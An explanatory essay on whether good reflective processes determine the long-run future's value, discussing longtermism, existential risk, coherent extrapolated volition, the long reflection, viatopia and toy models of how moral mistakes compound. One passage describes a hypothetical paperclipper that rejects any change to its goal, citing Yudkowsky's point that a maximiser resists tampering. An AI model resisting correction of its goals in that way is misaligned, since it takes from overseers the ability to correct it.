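# Whether good reflective processes are a key determinant of the long-run future's value

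## The question and the background it needs

A good reflective process is a way of making and revising collective decisions. It reliably finds and corrects moral and factual errors, and people act on its results. Courts of appeal, scientific journals and ordinary moral argument all correct some of these errors, but none does so very reliably. Some philosophers who study the long-run future think its value will depend heavily on whether humanity comes to have such a process. Others expect survival, the distribution of power, bargaining between groups or competition to matter more, and a few doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values.

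Two imagined civilisations illustrate the disagreement. Both avoid extinction, grow enormously rich and spread beyond Earth. Each also starts with a serious moral mistake that almost none of its members recognise. History has many such mistakes. In an interview reprinted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), the moral philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally committed but still thought slavery justified, because he believed some people could not have good lives without it. The first civilisation has habits and institutions that reveal such mistakes, and it changes course when they do. The second lacks these and takes its mistake to every planet it settles. After a million years, the two may differ greatly in value, and the question is how much of that difference is explained by the ability to notice and correct moral errors.

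Reflection may not explain the whole difference in value between the two civilisations. The second might have kind rulers by luck, or contain groups that make different mistakes and strike bargains that soften the worst of them. A civilisation that corrects itself well is probably also peaceful and free of tyrants, so some of the difference is due to peace and freedom. The comparison also assumes that both civilisations survive, so it deliberately leaves out the possibility that reflection helps a civilisation to survive.

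### Concepts behind the question

Most of the interest in this question comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, define a strong version, on which the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect the long-term future. Much of the argument is about how big the future could be. In another interview that MichaelA reprints, MacAskill says the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, and that the stars will burn out in a hundred trillion years. People don't have to be consequentialists, who judge acts wholly by their outcomes, to be interested in the question. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, accepts that special obligations to people alive now, and limits on what anyone may do to bring about a good result,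 can matter alongside the long-term consequences.

An existential catastrophe destroys almost all of the future's potential value. Extinction is the clearest case, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), also included any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. One of his four classes of existential risk, "shrieks", covers futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.

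Bostrom's definition is so broad that if the second civilisation's mistake is bad enough and permanent, it has suffered an existential catastrophe without ever coming near extinction. Anyone who works on reflection is then reducing existential risk. MacAskill separates near-term catastrophes that leave a future worth roughly nothing, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from the slower process of settling for a tenth of what was possible. It only makes sense to ask whether survival or reflection matters more if we make some separation of this kind.

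Maxipok is Bostrom's rule that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb and explicitly said it was not absolutely valid. Maxipok puts any two civilisations that avoid existential catastrophe in the same class. MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule because they think futures without such a catastrophe can differ widely in value.

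A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, made by some means other than preventing existential catastrophe. A little algebra separates it from work on survival. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and count catastrophe itself as zero. The expected value of the future is then P × K. An action that moves these quantities from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ adds

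(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. To show that the second term could be large, they imagine a dictator who rules a perfectly stable world regime. Humanity survives, but the value of its society could lie almost anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being moved by it.

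Over spans like these, a change matters much only if it lasts. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or the distribution of power become fixed for a very long time. MacAskill and Assadi think people now alive may see several moments of lock-in, especially around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Their examples include a permanent world government, decisions on the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. They suggest that some of these could be delayed, for instance by temporarily banning space settlement or by requiring governments to renew major treaties explicitly. Lock-in is also why timing matters to the two civilisations. If the first discovers its mistake a century after writing it into a constitution that nobody can amend, its ability to discover mistakes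 will have helped it very little.

Moral realists and antirealists can both ask the question about the two civilisations, although talk of moral mistakes seems to assume that there is something to be mistaken about. Realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and antirealists deny this. MacAskill suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simple example of how a person can be wrong by their own standards. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

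Fred can at least open the box to check, but there may be no equivalent way to check a moral view. The translation also has a drawback. If moral realism is true, there is one standard for comparing the two civilisations, but if it is false, two people's ideal reflections might lead to different conclusions. They could then rank the same pair of futures differently without either having made a mistake.

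### How the idea developed

Bostrom's paper on existential risks, which includes Maxipok, was first written in 2001 and appeared in a journal in 2002. In May 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would use a model of humanity to work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", and act where those wishes agree. MacAskill instead wanted people to do the reflecting. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which the reference entry *Long reflection* dates to 19 January 2018, he described a long reflection, in which perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years debating what is of value before committing civilisation to any one course. Elsewhere he called it reckless to tell AI systems to find out what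 is right and then do it. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* came out on 5 March 2020 and, as quoted in *What is existential security*, made the long reflection the middle phase of a strategy for humanity, after lasting safety and before the achievement of its potential. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed good reflective governance, meaning a world steered by a good enough process, as a target alongside avoiding catastrophe. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*, published on 3 August 2025, argued that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves priority roughly comparable to survival itself. His essay *Viatopia* was published on 7 January 2026 by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He uses the word viatopia for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and the long reflection is one proposal for what it might look like.

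### Four senses of "key determinant"

The claim that reflection is a key determinant of the future's value could mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may not support another.

The claim might be that a good reflective process is a necessary condition for a great future, as oxygen is for a fire. On this reading, no future achieves most of the value open to it unless a good reflective process contributed. In practice, people defend the weaker claim that exceptions are very improbable. Even with good reflection, a future might not be great, because there may be many other necessary conditions, such as survival.

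Or the claim might be about which factor would add the most value if someone fixed it completely and left the rest alone. For a family that spends half its income on rent, free housing would help more than making anything else free. MacAskill compares Surviving and Flourishing in this way. Surviving (P in the formula above) is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing (K) is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose, as an illustration close to his own views, that Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent. Removing all risk of catastrophe adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of that best feasible value. Raising Flourishing to its maximum without changing the risk adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. On the same figures, raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much as removing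 all the risk.

These figures depend on the two starting estimates. The 72 per cent covers everything that holds a surviving future below the best feasible one, not just poor reflection. It could include a grossly unequal division of power or indifference to what is right. Crediting reflection with the whole amount would require showing that better reflection would also fix these other problems. The two factors are also not independent. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than most to be badly coordinated or poorly directed, so the futures that survival work saves may be worth less than the average surviving future.

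A person deciding what to work on wants to know where an extra unit of effort adds most. Suppose a student has one free evening before exams in physics and history. She has far more marks to gain in physics, where she understands almost nothing, but she can't learn physics in an evening, whereas she can memorize a good many dates for history. A problem affecting the long-run future can likewise be large and yet offer little return on an hour's work. MacAskill concedes this, and thinks Flourishing is probably the less tractable of his two factors. He regards that as the strongest argument against his position, and for that reason does not rank Flourishing above Surviving.

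In the remaining sense, a key determinant is the factor that explains most of the difference between one possible future and another. Children need food to grow, but in a town where every child eats well, food explains hardly any of the differences in adult height. If half the children went hungry, food would explain a good deal of the difference, though the biology of growth would be the same. An answer in this sense therefore always depends on which futures are being compared and how probable each of them is. If every civilisation that survived went on to reflect equally well, reflection would explain none of the variation among surviving futures, however much each of them owed to it. The story of the two civilisations assumes variation by making one of them good at correcting itself and the other bad. No thought experiment can settle whether the futures actually open to humanity vary that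 much.

A factor can be indispensable and still be a poor place to put effort. A fire needs oxygen, but someone laying one in a grate spends no time on supplying it, because the room is already full of it. They split kindling instead. Other things would catch, so the kindling isn't strictly necessary, but ten more minutes spent splitting it make a difference. Good reflection could likewise be indispensable and yet a poor place to put effort, for either of two reasons. Humanity may be nearly certain to develop a good process once it is rich and safe, in which case extra help now adds little. Or nobody today may have any way to make a good process more likely.

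Lukas Gloor made a related point in an essay that MichaelA excerpts. He was responding to the advice that people whose moral views prioritize preventing very bad outcomes should focus on preventing extinction and leave the ethics to wiser descendants. Gloor replied that if careful, modest and altruistic thinkers do end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been averted. He expected most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people have any say. On his argument, a plan that works only if reflective people take charge helps in the futures that need it least. The argument does not count against work that makes such people more likely to take charge, and the value of additional work of that kind depends on how much anyone can now change that likelihood.

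## What a good reflective process is

A definition of a good reflective process has to rest on features that someone could look for in a society without knowing how its future turns out. If the term simply meant whatever leads to a great future, the claim that great futures need a good reflective process would be true by definition. Four features seem necessary. People in the society can find moral and factual errors in their collective beliefs. They start from values and habits of thought that contain what matters, at least in rough form. They want to act on what they find. And they have enough authority that their decisions change the course of events.

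Cotton-Barratt's description of good reflective governance mentions only good enough reflective processes and a good enough starting point. He assumes motivation and authority by supposing that such a process already controls the future. None of these four has to be perfect at the outset. He also includes a "good-enough forebear" of a good process, because the people running it would see that it is important to leave their successors at least as well equipped to make decisions. A court system that begins with poor rules of evidence could still qualify if its judges keep asking which convictions were mistaken and change the rules accordingly.

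### Four hard cases

A paperclipper, a stock character in writing about AI, is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Cotton-Barratt imagines a thoughtful one in charge of the world. It reasons superbly, corrects its mistakes about metallurgy, and has the will and the power to act on its conclusions. When someone argues that it should care about suffering, it judges the proposal by how many paperclips would result, and rejects it. Yudkowsky made the general point that a machine that maximises a fixed goal won't let anyone tamper with that goal. The paperclipper lacks only a decent starting point, but that is enough to make the future it creates worthless. Some moral realists would reply that a good enough reasoner must eventually see the moral truth and be moved by it, in which case the starting point would matter much less.

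Cotton-Barratt also imagines a reflective dictatorship that misses what is valuable, though the fault is harder to locate in this case. The dictator is human, presumably began with some concern for other people, and may sincerely want to do what is right. But he probably has no way to find his own errors. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that people tend to reflect well on their values because they have to deal with one another, and a supreme ruler largely doesn't. Wiblin adds that people who gain influence even in an ordinary organisation stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. The dictator may also start with bad values. MacAskill cites Stalin, Hitler and Mao to argue that the people who reach total power are not a random sample of humanity. These three are weak evidence about a ruler who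 sincerely wanted to reflect, but MacAskill thinks that any single person probably has the wrong moral view even after reflecting.

Next, imagine an academy of moral philosophers who have correctly worked out which of their society's practices are wrong, but whose published findings nobody outside reads. The philosophers reason well from good premises and would act if they could, but their society has no good reflective process, because its errors stay uncorrected. Giving the academy a veto over legislation would supply the missing authority. Persuading the legislators to care would also work, since they already have authority and lack only the motivation. So the same people needn't have all four features, as long as the features work together in one society. Bruce (2020), in *Politics and Reflection*, finds a similar worry in Herodotus and Thucydides, who were aware that too much emphasis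 on reflection can draw people away from political engagement altogether.

Authority can be missing even when everyone is willing to listen. Suppose ten fishing towns share a lake. Everyone understands that the fish are running out, agrees that it would be wrong to leave their grandchildren an empty lake, and would gladly halve their catch if the other towns did the same. But each town knows that cutting back alone would just leave more fish for the others, so they all keep fishing. They have made no moral or factual error, but they have no way to act together on their conclusions. Authority must therefore include the practical ability to ensure that joint decisions are carried out. Without it, a civilisation might understand why its arms race is a mistake and still be unable to stop.

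### Who reflects, for how long, and whom the result binds

Philosophers and AI researchers have described several processes that might qualify, and these differ a good deal in their practical arrangements.

| Account | Who reflects | For how long | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | One person, testing their own judgements | No fixed end, and perhaps never complete | That person |
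| Coherent extrapolated volition | A machine, modelling what humanity would want | No set period, since the model does the reflecting | Everyone, wherever the machine acts |
| Long reflection | Humanity as a whole | Centuries to a million years | Everyone, since irreversible choices wait for it |
| Good reflective governance | Unspecified | Indefinitely | Everyone in the world it steers |
| Viatopia | People, singly and in collective deliberation | As long as it takes, perhaps briefly | Depends on the version |

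John Rawls set out reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from considered judgements, which are those they reach when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for general principles that fit and explain these judgements, and where a principle and a judgement clash, they revise one of them. For example, someone who is sure that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, but who also likes the principle that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, would have to revise one of the two. In the narrow version of the method, a person makes only small changes to their initial judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured though he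 doubted that anyone could complete it, they consider every plausible principle and the arguments for it, along with relevant scientific theories, and may change their mind about anything.

Coherence alone is a weak test for errors, because a person can make their beliefs fit together by using one of them to support the others. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required background theories to have some support besides the judgements they help to justify. This removes one kind of circularity, but a person can still build a coherent view around a grossly mistaken judgement that they hold confidently. The method also gives nobody authority over anyone else. Rawls did hope that it would have political results, and Bruce reads him as seeking a theory of justice that could command agreement and so produce stability. Bruce contrasts him with Hannah Arendt, who doubted that reflection could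 reach such conclusions and valued it for cultivating conscience and judgement. If she was right, a society could reflect a great deal and still reach few conclusions that it could act on.

Coherent extrapolated volition has a machine model how people would reflect, instead of having them do the reflecting themselves. The model corrects for more than ignorance of the facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the machine does not count the murder as something Fred wants. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining such a conclusion to the present person its "distance". The distance is short if Fred would readily agree on hearing the explanation,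 and long if he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. When the distance is long, Yudkowsky's original rules would have the machine give much more weight to warnings from people's future selves than to their positive recommendations.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where people's extrapolated wishes could settle on several different outcomes, he wanted the machine to keep those options open and not choose between them. He also meant the scheme only as an "initial dynamic" to find out what people would want in its place, which could be a legislature or a constitution. The design needs almost no separate provision for motivation or authority, since the machine acts on whatever it finds. The result therefore depends on how accurately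 the machine models what people would want. Yudkowsky thought that a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say, but he did not apply that rule to the machine.

In the long reflection, living people make the judgments. In the interviews MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggests that AI systems would do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new experiences that inform people's moral views, while people would make the decisions or hand them over only gradually. He would commit in advance only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, better knowledge of the facts, more empathy and more time. If some disagreements persisted, people might compromise by devoting part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

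Even sympathisers don't take the timetable literally. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never intended an exact proposal, and treats a thousand-year freeze on progress as unworkable, though it argues for something similar. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. The economist Robin Hanson called it a "crazy bad idea". The plan's order, safety first and reflection second, is also a problem, because the entry *Long reflection* points to pervasive trade-offs between reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open. For instance, a world government strong enough to stop every dangerous experiment might be very hard to remove afterwards. People would then have to make some of the choices they had meant to save for the reflection while still making the world safe.

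Cotton-Barratt avoids the term because he isn't sure that reflection would be a distinct phase. Under good reflective governance, it could continue into the deep future, with people taking up new questions as they arise, some of them local to one part of civilisation. This fits how moral questions tend to arise, since nobody in 1800 could have worked out what people owe to digital minds. But his account is vague. He does not say who would reflect or through what institutions, and he defines the basin of good reflective governance partly by the great future it eventually leads to, so people inside it might have trouble telling that they were.

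### Viatopia

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), an annotated version of his viatopia essay, defines a viatopia numerically as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. If that outcome scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a viatopia needs an expected value of at least 50. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction therefore qualifies, with an expected value of 60, but a perfectly safe society that is certain to end up at 40 falls short.

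This definition does not mention reflection. A society could qualify because a benevolent dictator happens to have the right plan, although MacAskill allows people who care about process to hold that no future reached through a dictator seizing power could be near-best. Some versions of viatopia involve little organised debate. In Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose their ideal on others. MacAskill's similar proposal relies on individual free choice to make the best societies win out over time. People there would correct many of their mistakes by moving to a different community.

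MacAskill does give two provisional lists of what a viatopia might contain. He models one on Rawls's primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's primary goods would be:

- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
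- the means to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

The other list contains conditions that help a society steer:

- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- encouraging people to reflect on their values and helping them to do it well
- structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time
- designing decision-making processes that help people realise what they value
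- making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

The lists cover error-finding, motivation and some of what authority requires, but not the values people start with, so a society could have every item and still start with the wrong ones. David Mathers, replying to MacAskill, noticed that the lists also leave out the concentration of power and wealth. A month later, in the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued for distributing power widely, and the interview's summary includes who should hold power as one of the key questions about viatopia.

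MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches to the future. The first, utopianism, is to describe an ideal society and aim for it. He objects that writers since Plato have confidently described perfect societies that later generations found appalling, and he expects our own attempts to fare no better. The second is to fix the most urgent problem, then look for the next one. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it protopianism. It resembles climbing in fog by always walking uphill, which may leave a hiker stuck on top of a small hill. MacAskill thinks this approach is inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence. Reformers will then need some basis for choosing between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

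Simon, a commenter, asked him when the viatopian and the piecemeal reformer would act differently, given that both want abundance, knowledge and peace. The best example in the essay is the choice about the speed of AI, but it only partly answers the question, because a viatopian would know to ask which option leaves society better able to steer itself but might still be unsure of the answer.

### Options, intelligence and legitimacy

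People who reflect need open options to act on what they discover. But a society could keep its options open for ten thousand years without reflecting. It could also reflect well and then close an option on purpose, as a country does when it abolishes slavery in its constitution.

Intelligence makes errors easier to find, which is why MacAskill counts higher IQ, other things being equal, as good for a long reflection. But intelligence does not improve the paperclipper's goal. People can also use it to defend conclusions they reached for bad reasons, as a smarter Fred might have done by inventing a better story about why Steve needed to be stopped.

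Democratic legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide on other people's behalf, which is a separate question from whether they decide well. An unelected academy can be right, and a fair vote can endorse a serious moral mistake, especially when those who suffer from it, such as future generations and animals, have no vote. Yudkowsky argues against giving AI programmers a larger say than anyone else, both because they may not be the wisest people and because taking more than an equal share would be unfair. Someone who thinks the programmers are wiser still has to answer the objection about fairness. Legitimacy also matters in practice, because people are more likely to go along with a decision if they accept that those who made it had the right to do so.

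### The specification problem

Nobody has a full list of what a good reflective process needs. Cotton-Barratt thinks it includes some principles of good thinking and some foundational moral values. He suspects that the range of adequate starting points is not vanishingly narrow, since he doubts that other humans in charge would be as bad by his values as a paperclipper, but he offers this as an intuition, not a careful argument. He also warns against committing early to any particular version. People trying to set up good reflective governance might instead create something like the reflective dictatorship, in which those in charge think hard forever and never find what they left out.

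He worries more about leaving a value out than about including too many. People running a good process can tell what matters from what doesn't, so they will eventually discard a superfluous value. But they may have no way to recover a missing one, because the values they already hold might not lead them to it. Leaving something out can even seem prudent. Rawls, for example, would have people set aside judgements they make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. Setting aside the hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have changed this person's mind.

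Yudkowsky put a similar worry in mathematical form. Suppose that the value of a possible future x is a sum

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

with one term for each thing people care about. (The number 245 just stands for "hundreds".) Programmers who copy only the first ten terms into a powerful machine will get one that ignores the other 235. It might keep everyone safe from harm by taking away their liberty, since liberty was the eleventh term.

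Yet Yudkowsky was wary of adding rules, because a rule built into the initial design is often harder to remove later than it would have been to add. In his example, people who must compromise on every change to the rules must also compromise on whether to stop compromising, so they may never stop. For this reason, within days of drafting his own rules about how much agreement the machine would need, he made them optional extras.

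The two men disagree less than it seems, because they are thinking of different ingredients. People can examine an unnecessary value and drop it, but an unnecessary rule about how to change the rules is harder to drop because they have to follow it while trying to remove it. Cotton-Barratt similarly allows that a few ingredients might be "cancerous" and distort an otherwise good process from the inside. He gives no example, but a ban on questioning a founding text would be one. Together, their arguments favour starting with a wide range of values and very few fixed rules. Coherent extrapolated volition comes close to this, since it takes in everything people care about and tries to settle as little as possible about what should replace it.

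Cotton-Barratt advises holding off from choosing. People can usually make specific plans for less than twenty years ahead, and can foresee very little of what their actions will do after a thousand years, or perhaps much sooner. He would like the world to enter good reflective governance between those two limits. In the meantime, he favours encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action across society, building tools that help with these, and studying what good reflective governance might look like, so that whoever eventually has to choose is less likely to choose badly.

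Even this requires some idea of what would count as an improvement. Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogies are a partial answer. A teenager with no idea what to do in life can still tell that an education will help, and lost hikers can see that heading for higher ground makes sense. This reasoning works well enough for wealth, peace and safety, but less well for finding moral errors. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so it is hard to see how anyone could arrange for the better ones to win without first taking sides. Wei Dai thinks a solution would need at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical reasoning ought to work) convincing enough that everyone ends up accepting it.

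In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares viatopia to the work of the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a deliberative process, with room for experiment, rather than a particular outcome. However, the process also protected some particular outcomes. Article V lets later generations amend almost any part of the Constitution, but it shielded the import of slaves from amendment until 1808, and it still forbids depriving any state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

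## Why great futures may need deliberate steering

A good reflective process is hard to describe and may be hard to set up, so it matters whether humanity could reach a great future without one. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is extremely unlikely. His argument has four steps:

1. To get close to the best futures open to it, a civilisation has to make many decisions correctly.
2. It is extremely unlikely to get all of them right, or nearly all, by chance.
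3. So in the great futures, some process makes good decisions systematically.
4. Humanity's chance of establishing such a process is not vanishingly small.

He concludes that if the future does turn out great, a good reflective process almost certainly helped to steer it there.

The conclusion depends on the last step. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation with a good process reaches a great future 60 per cent of the time, and one without it 0.1 per cent of the time. If 5,000 of 100,000 equally likely futures contain a good process, 3,000 of those turn out great, along with 95 of the rest, so about 97 per cent of the great futures had a good process. If only one of the 100,000 contains a good process, there are about 100 great futures, and nearly all of them came about without one.

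A civilisation could also decide well without reflecting well. Suppose its founders happened to write down the right answer to every important moral question. Their descendants could decide well just by obeying the text, without ever correcting a mistake. This would take one enormous stroke of luck instead of many smaller ones. Cotton-Barratt could reply that no founders can anticipate every question, so their descendants would eventually have to work out some answers themselves. That seems right for a civilisation that lasts millions of years, though there is still a small chance that luck would be enough.

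### How the possible futures might be distributed

Cotton-Barratt pictures possible futures as falling into clusters. He judges them by a broadly consequentialist view that he might endorse on reflection, and he gives no figures.

| Kind of future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Very high, and roughly equal | Reasonable |
| Fine | Positive, but small beside the great futures | Reasonable |
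| Non-futures, such as extinction | Close to zero | Reasonable |
| Bad | Negative, but small beside the hellish futures | Reasonable |
| Hellish | Extremely negative | Small |

He expects the great futures to be similar in value because a process that gets most decisions right will probably get nearly all of them right. Value would then depend mainly on how much matter and energy the civilisation can use, which he doesn't expect to vary much. Even a long delay before settling space would lose only a small share of the total. Futures that achieve a middling fraction of the possible value would mostly be those where different groups divide up the reachable universe. He thinks the possibility of trade makes these less likely, and he leaves them out.

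In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi dispute this gap in the middle, arguing against a dichotomous view on which likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended a weaker version of that view, suggesting that most of the things people could lock in that lead away from the best outcomes at all would leave civilisation with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. Even if that is right, survival isn't all that matters, because Cotton-Barratt's fine futures avoid extinction but are still worth little compared with the great ones.

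"Little" here only means little compared with the best futures. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that describing such futures as fractions of the best one can make them sound barren. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one might still be far better than the world today, and the joy and freedom in it would be real.

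### How a future that looks good could lose most of its value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much has to go right for the future to be mostly great. They call a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. They define these fractions by gambles, so a future has half the value of the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. They admit that their view is not intuitive when put this way. It implies that many futures that sound wonderful are worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction.

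Part of Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence is historical. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and ranks fixed by birth. Moral beliefs, not a shortage of resources, kept these practices going, and often even the victims did not see that the practices were wrong. Both writers think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, which may be enough to cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

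People who reject that example often have one of their own. Someone who opposes abortion sees more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. A socialist sees extreme inequality and alienated workers, and a devout believer may see most of humanity following the wrong faith. These views can't all be right, but according to each of them, the world has already lost much of the value it could have had.

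Some of today's flaws might disappear as people grow richer, without anyone aiming at the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which this has happened. At any time, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. An easygoing liberal might say this is about as good as things can get.

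A future in which everyone lives well could still be far too small. If every extra happy life makes the world better, a civilisation that stays in the solar system might have less than a billionth of the value of one that fills the galaxy. But not everyone agrees that more happy lives are better. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and lives below the threshold subtract value, so a vast population of happy but very short lives could be worse than no population at all.

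Digital beings pose a similar problem. If people own them as they now own software, most minds may live much worse lives than they could have had. Giving digital beings full voting rights also carries a risk, because they could multiply quickly, outvote everyone else and end up running society. That would be a disaster if something about human values is distinctively important.

The implications of different theories of wellbeing could also diverge. Today they are similar, because health, money and education help people on almost any theory. But a civilisation that can design minds might fill space with machines in a state of bliss. That future would be superb if conscious experience is all that matters, but it would lose nearly all its potential value if friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too.

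Moorhouse and MacAskill list several more issues, including how to divide the resources of other star systems and how heavily to discount the future. Another is a bad reflective process, in which the first generation with enough power locks in values it never examined. They treat this as one possible error among many, but Cotton-Barratt would say it explains many of the other errors, because a civilisation that reflected well would be more likely to notice them.

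The list shows only that such mistakes are possible. Nobody has direct evidence about how often a rich, free and well-informed civilisation would make them.

### When one mistake is enough

A single flaw can ruin a future if its value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill let

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ,

where each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of the future is (1/2)ⁿ, which for five factors is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If that 0.48 stands for the best feasible future, fewer than 2 per cent of futures are mostly great. High averages don't help much either. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99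 and 0.87 on six factors has an average of 0.78 but a value of 0.02. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person whose health, work and friendships are all excellent except that they have severe depression.

To illustrate what a good process would add, suppose a great future requires the right answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and the answers are independent. A civilisation with a 50 per cent chance on each question gets them all right with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance on each, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Nearly doubling the accuracy on each question therefore makes success about 600 times as likely. A civilisation with a mediocre process, which gives it an 80 per cent chance on each question, would still fail about nine times out of ten.

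The answers probably aren't independent, though. Suppose half of the possible civilisations are wise and have a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, while the other half are foolish and have a 5 per cent chance. For someone who doesn't know which kind they live in, the chance of a right answer to any one question is still 50 per cent. But the chance of ten right answers is about 30 per cent, so great futures needn't be rare.

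This does not refute Cotton-Barratt. Nearly all the great futures in the example come from wise civilisations, and whatever makes them wise is the kind of systematic cause he expects to find. Correlation counts against him only if something other than good reflection causes it. For instance, wealth and security might lead people to the right answers without much thought.

His argument is weaker if losses add up. If each of the ten questions is worth a tenth of the total value, a civilisation with a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right achieves half of what is possible on average, and has a 62 per cent chance of achieving at least half. Raising its accuracy to 95 per cent would less than double the expected value. Even if the losses multiply, they may be small. If each mistake removes a tenth of the remaining value, a civilisation that answers at random keeps about 60 per cent on average,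 and one that gets every question wrong keeps 35 per cent. So the argument works only if some mistakes destroy most of the value by themselves, or if there are a great many smaller ones.

### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Whether mistakes lose that much value depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the futures in which humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is. They call a moral view "fussy" if very few of these futures, say less than 1 per cent, are mostly great by its standards. The larger the share that is mostly great, the more "easygoing" the view.

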